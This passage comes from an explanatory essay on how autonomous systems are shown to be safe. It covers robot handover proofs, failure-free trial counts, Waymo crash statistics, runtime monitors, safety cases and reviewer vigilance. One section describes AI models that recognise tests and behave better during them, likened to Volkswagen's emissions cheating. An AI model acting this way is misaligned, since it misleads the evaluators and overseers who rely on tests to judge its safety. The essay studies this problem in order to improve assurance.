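This assumption matters most for the rule that the robot must not hand over the object to someone who isn't ready. The proof gave a 100% chance that the robot obeys the rule, but the person in the model was always ready, so the robot could not break it. The volunteers were always ready too. In the simulation, the robot passed all 53 tests of the rule, but these match the 53 runs in which a sensor wrongly reported a ready person as unready. None of the methods established what happens when a sensor mistakes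 a distracted person for a ready one.

A model can also include what the person believes. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) introduces a logic for statements about trust, defined there as one agent's subjective evaluation of another's ability to complete a task. An engineer could use it to ask how likely a nurse is to come to trust a care robot enough to rely on it. No program can answer every question of this kind, but the paper identifies restricted versions that a program can answer, some of them efficiently. The answers still depend on a correct description of how people form trust, and the experiments on trust and reliability suggest that people form it very differently from one another and from one situation to the next.

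### How many trials without a failure are enough

Operating records avoid the need to model the world, but they require a lot of experience if failures are rare. Suppose a system fails once in N trials on average, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in N, n must be large enough to make this chance 5% or less:

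(1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/N) ≈ 3N

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when N is large, ln(1 − 1/N) is about −1/N. An engineer who wants to show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 handovers therefore needs about 3,000 handovers without a failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

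If the death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20%, rather than showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety before release by test driving alone.

Their calculation leaves out what else engineers know about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence they already had. Suppose proofs and track tests have made engineers 90% sure that a car causes a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers, with a 10% chance that it causes just as many. By Bayes' rule, about 76 million miles without a death would raise their confidence to 95%. This is much less than 275 million, but if the initial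 90% is too high, the engineers will reach 95% after too few miles.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

The largest public record of driverless operation comes from Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a record without a single death. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare death rates. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, estimates in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that a billion miles will be needed.

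Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide firmer evidence. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study of Waymo's earlier record.

| | Waymo's own analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Baseline | human drivers in the same areas, with an allowance for unreported injury crashes | human drivers in the same four cities |
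| Crashes that a person would typically report to the police | not in the main results | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | not in the summary |

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind the IIHS result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on 64 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few miles to compare.

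The crash rates of human drivers and autonomous vehicles are difficult to compare fairly because people don't report many of their crashes, while companies have to report even minor ones. IIHS researchers read the companies' reports and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of 736 crashes. Waymo instead raised the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, its figures would still show about 74% fewer injury crashes, rather than 82%.

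Driverless taxis also often travel empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes above a certain severity, 28% of driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had someone inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash. It adds that crashes in which an airbag inflates have fallen by a similar amount, and that airbag inflation doesn't depend on whether the taxi is empty.

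The reply makes it unlikely that empty cars explain the whole benefit. But someone deciding whether to take a taxi wants to know the risk of riding in one, and trips without passengers provide little evidence about that risk.

The record is more directly useful for people in a passive role outside the car. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected. The improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as it hit them. Sudden braking could make other drivers hit a driverless car more often, but Jang found no sign of this.

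Critics object to comparing robotaxis with the average driver. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* argues that robotaxis would replace professional drivers, whom it describes as 14 times safer than the city's average driver. According to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*, the report found that Waymo's cars had serious or fatal crashes at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire vehicles. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls this conclusion wrong.

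Open Plans is right to consider which drivers the taxis would replace, but its comparison is weak. It compares Waymo's crashes in other cities with those of New York's for-hire fleet, and its researchers acknowledge discrepancies in the city's data. Serious crashes are also so rare that a few can change the result. Waymo's own figures imply about three by June 2026, compared with 58 for average drivers over the same distance, so one more would raise its rate by about a third. Three crashes are enough to show a large difference from average drivers, but too few to settle a close comparison with the safest professional drivers.

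The record is also weak evidence about conditions the cars have rarely met. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, and the cities it covers get very little snow. The record doesn't apply to other companies' cars either. IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that incident reports help regulators notice problems, but that comparisons need a measure of how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong.

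The companies also write the crash reports that regulators and researchers use. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the descriptions in these reports. In 26 crashes, the position of the damage showed that the driverless car had run into something, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang suggests that its classifications reflected the operators' way of describing events. Jang therefore based the main analysis of which vehicle hit the other on the recorded position of the damage.

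### Monitoring systems in use

Runtime monitoring checks whether a system meets its requirements while it is working. For example, one requirement in Webster and colleagues' study is that a robot's hand must move at less than 250 millimetres per second whenever it is within 10 centimetres of a person. A monitor could check this and, if the robot breaks the rule, stop it, alert someone or record the event.

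A monitor only has to check the states that occur, rather than every possible state, so it can check properties that are hard to prove. Webster and colleagues' proof did not cover speed because their model didn't represent it. When they ran recordings of the physical trials through monitors, they found that the robot had exceeded its restricted starting speed in 20 of 98 trials.

A monitor that relies on a system's own sensors misses whatever those sensors miss. In Webster and colleagues' simulation, the robot appeared to hand over the object in all 446 cases where the person was ready. But the monitor counted people as ready only when the robot's sensors registered them as ready. In the physical trials, researchers judged readiness by watching, and the robot succeeded in 88 of 98 cases. Webster and colleagues recommend independent sensors for checking real systems.

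A monitor must also act in time. If a robot's hand is moving at 250 millimetres per second and takes a fifth of a second to stop after an alarm, it will travel up to 50 millimetres further. This may be acceptable for a padded arm but not for one holding a knife. Some failures leave no time for correction, so monitoring can help only by giving engineers information they can use to prevent the next one.

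### Why a verdict doesn't carry over to the next version

Software updates weaken the case for relying on an old record. Suppose a fleet drives 270 million miles without a death, using ten versions of its software for 27 million miles each. If any update could have affected safety, each version's record shows only that it causes fewer than one death per 9 million miles, a limit about ten times the rate for human drivers. Treating the 270 million miles as a single record assumes that every version is about equally safe.

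Waymo combines software releases in most of its analysis, because splitting the miles by release would make the results less certain. This is reasonable for estimating how the service has affected safety so far, but it is less informative about the next update. Koopman says in Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo is not in the Vision Zero toolbox data* (2026), "When you make a big change to software, you might find new problems." The same article reports that Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly passed school buses that had their stop signs out while children were getting off. An excellent average record can hide a fault like this, because most miles don't involve a school bus.

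Engineers need to repeat their checks after updating an autonomous system. They can prove again that the changed design meets a requirement, rerun simulations of earlier failures and compare how the old and new versions behave in the same situations. They also need some new tests, because developers may have adjusted the software until it passed the old ones. To save time, they may repeat only the checks that the update could affect, but this relies on their judging its effects correctly. For example, an update that lets a robot move faster may leave its software for detecting people unchanged but give people less time to react.

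Another company may change an AI agent after it has been tested. A hospital might test an agent thoroughly and keep using it after the supplier has replaced its language model, but the results apply only to the agent with its old model. Anyone who relies on a test or a crash record needs to know which version it covers. Tesla blacked out this information in its reports on the two cars that stopped in motorway lanes.

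### Safety arguments

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. For a robot that hands tools to factory workers, the smaller claims might be that engineers have identified the hazards, that the robot lets go of a tool only when the worker is ready, and that it moves slowly near people. Engineers might support one of these claims with a proof and another with physical trials.

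Waymo uses a safety case and separate approval guidelines to decide whether each version of its software is ready for the road. After release, its crash data provide a check on that process. The company describes the goal as an "absence of unreasonable risk", which requires measurements and a judgment about what is reasonable. Because the safety case sets out the argument in writing, a reviewer can challenge a particular claim or ask for the evidence behind it.

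A missing hazard is hard for a reviewer to notice because the argument may be complete for every hazard listed. Evidence can also fail to support the claim it appears under. For example, Webster and colleagues' proof about unready people might convince a reviewer of a safety case who didn't realise that the model contained no unready people.

Another mistake is to treat safeguards as independent. A car and its driver may both miss the same pedestrian in the dark. The car's good record can also lead the driver to trust it and stop watching, which makes the driver less likely to catch its mistakes.

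The people who write a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, usually want the system to be approved. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that mattered, partly because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An independent reviewer with the time and authority to look for counterexamples could reduce this bias, but one who only checks that every part of the argument has a document attached probably won't.

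### AI models that recognise tests

Testing relies on a system behaving the same way in a test as it would in use. Some AI models can detect that they are probably being tested, from cues such as an artificial situation or implausible stakes. If a model then behaves more carefully than it otherwise would, the results will overstate its trustworthiness.

Volkswagen's emissions software detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and reduced its emissions during the test, while the same car polluted far more on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed this deliberately, but an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

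If a model completes 3,000 tests without a dangerous action, the 3N rule suggests that its rate of such actions is below 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper limit on the rate rises to 1 in 100. Making the tests harder to distinguish from real work would help much more than running more of the same kind.

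Testers usually don't know which tests a model has recognised as tests. Its reasoning may contain signs of recognition, but a lack of signs doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the test. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that the model would have behaved badly otherwise. Records from real use avoid much of this problem, but collecting them exposes real people to failures before anyone knows how often they occur.

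### Including the human reviewer in the calculation

Many systems rely on a person to catch what testing has missed. If d is the share of an agent's actions that are dangerous, and c is the share of dangerous actions that its reviewer catches, the share that gets through is

r = d(1 − c)

Suppose one in every 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous. If engineers assume that the reviewer catches 99% of the dangerous actions, they will expect one to get through in every 100,000 actions. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 86 will get through. A safety case based on careful measurements of the agent but a guess about the reviewer's vigilance could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 86.

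With the less vigilant reviewer, reaching the target of 0.01 would require the agent's own rate of dangerous actions to be about 1 in 86,000. By the 3N rule, showing this would take some 260,000 actions without a dangerous one. Improving the review, for example by making dangerous actions stand out, might be easier.

The two terms can also affect each other. Suppose engineers reduce an agent's dangerous actions from 1 to 0.1 per 1,000, but the reviewer becomes less attentive and catches 5% of them instead of 50%. The number that gets through falls from 0.5 to 0.095 per 1,000. This is about a fivefold reduction, while engineers who assumed that the reviewer hadn't changed would expect a tenfold one.

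The same applies to Webster and colleagues' robot. If one person in ten looked away during the handover and the robot correctly refused to let go, its success rate would fall from 88% to about 79%. If it sometimes let go anyway, people could get hurt. A company that wants to know c for its own reviewers has to measure it while they do their ordinary work, with the usual number of requests and interruptions.

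### Whether the evidence reaches users

Most users never read a proof or a safety case. Israelsen counts verification and certification among the assurances that can affect a user's trust, but notes that researchers who design such assurances often don't treat trust formally, so it is unclear how well the assurances work in practice.

A label is one way to summarise the evidence. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI, especially in higher-stakes scenarios. The respondents judged descriptions of AI systems rather than using real ones, so their role in the study doesn't clearly match any of the three types, although many AI decisions would put them in a passive role.

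This shows that a certificate can change how much people trust a system, but not that it makes their trust better calibrated. Someone who sees a label can't tell how demanding the audit was or whether it covered the current version. Their trust is warranted only to the extent that auditors refuse the label to undeserving systems and withdraw it when an update makes a system worse.

Published crash data give people more to examine, but the figures are hard to compare. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that the lack of a common measure adds to confusion and distrust about driverless cars. Waymo describes its taxis as more than ten times safer than the average human driver. Its latest figures imply about 19 times fewer crashes with serious injuries, but only five to six times fewer crashes with any injury. The IIHS study implies about three times fewer crashes of the kind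 people report to the police.

These figures describe different kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other. But a passenger who remembers only "ten times safer" could apply it to deaths, for which no reliable comparison exists, or to another company's taxis. A cyclist might care most about the 86% reduction in crashes that injure cyclists, which is less likely to appear in a headline. Publishing the data lets researchers check the company's claims, and users can benefit from those checks without reading the data themselves if they have some reason to trust the researchers.
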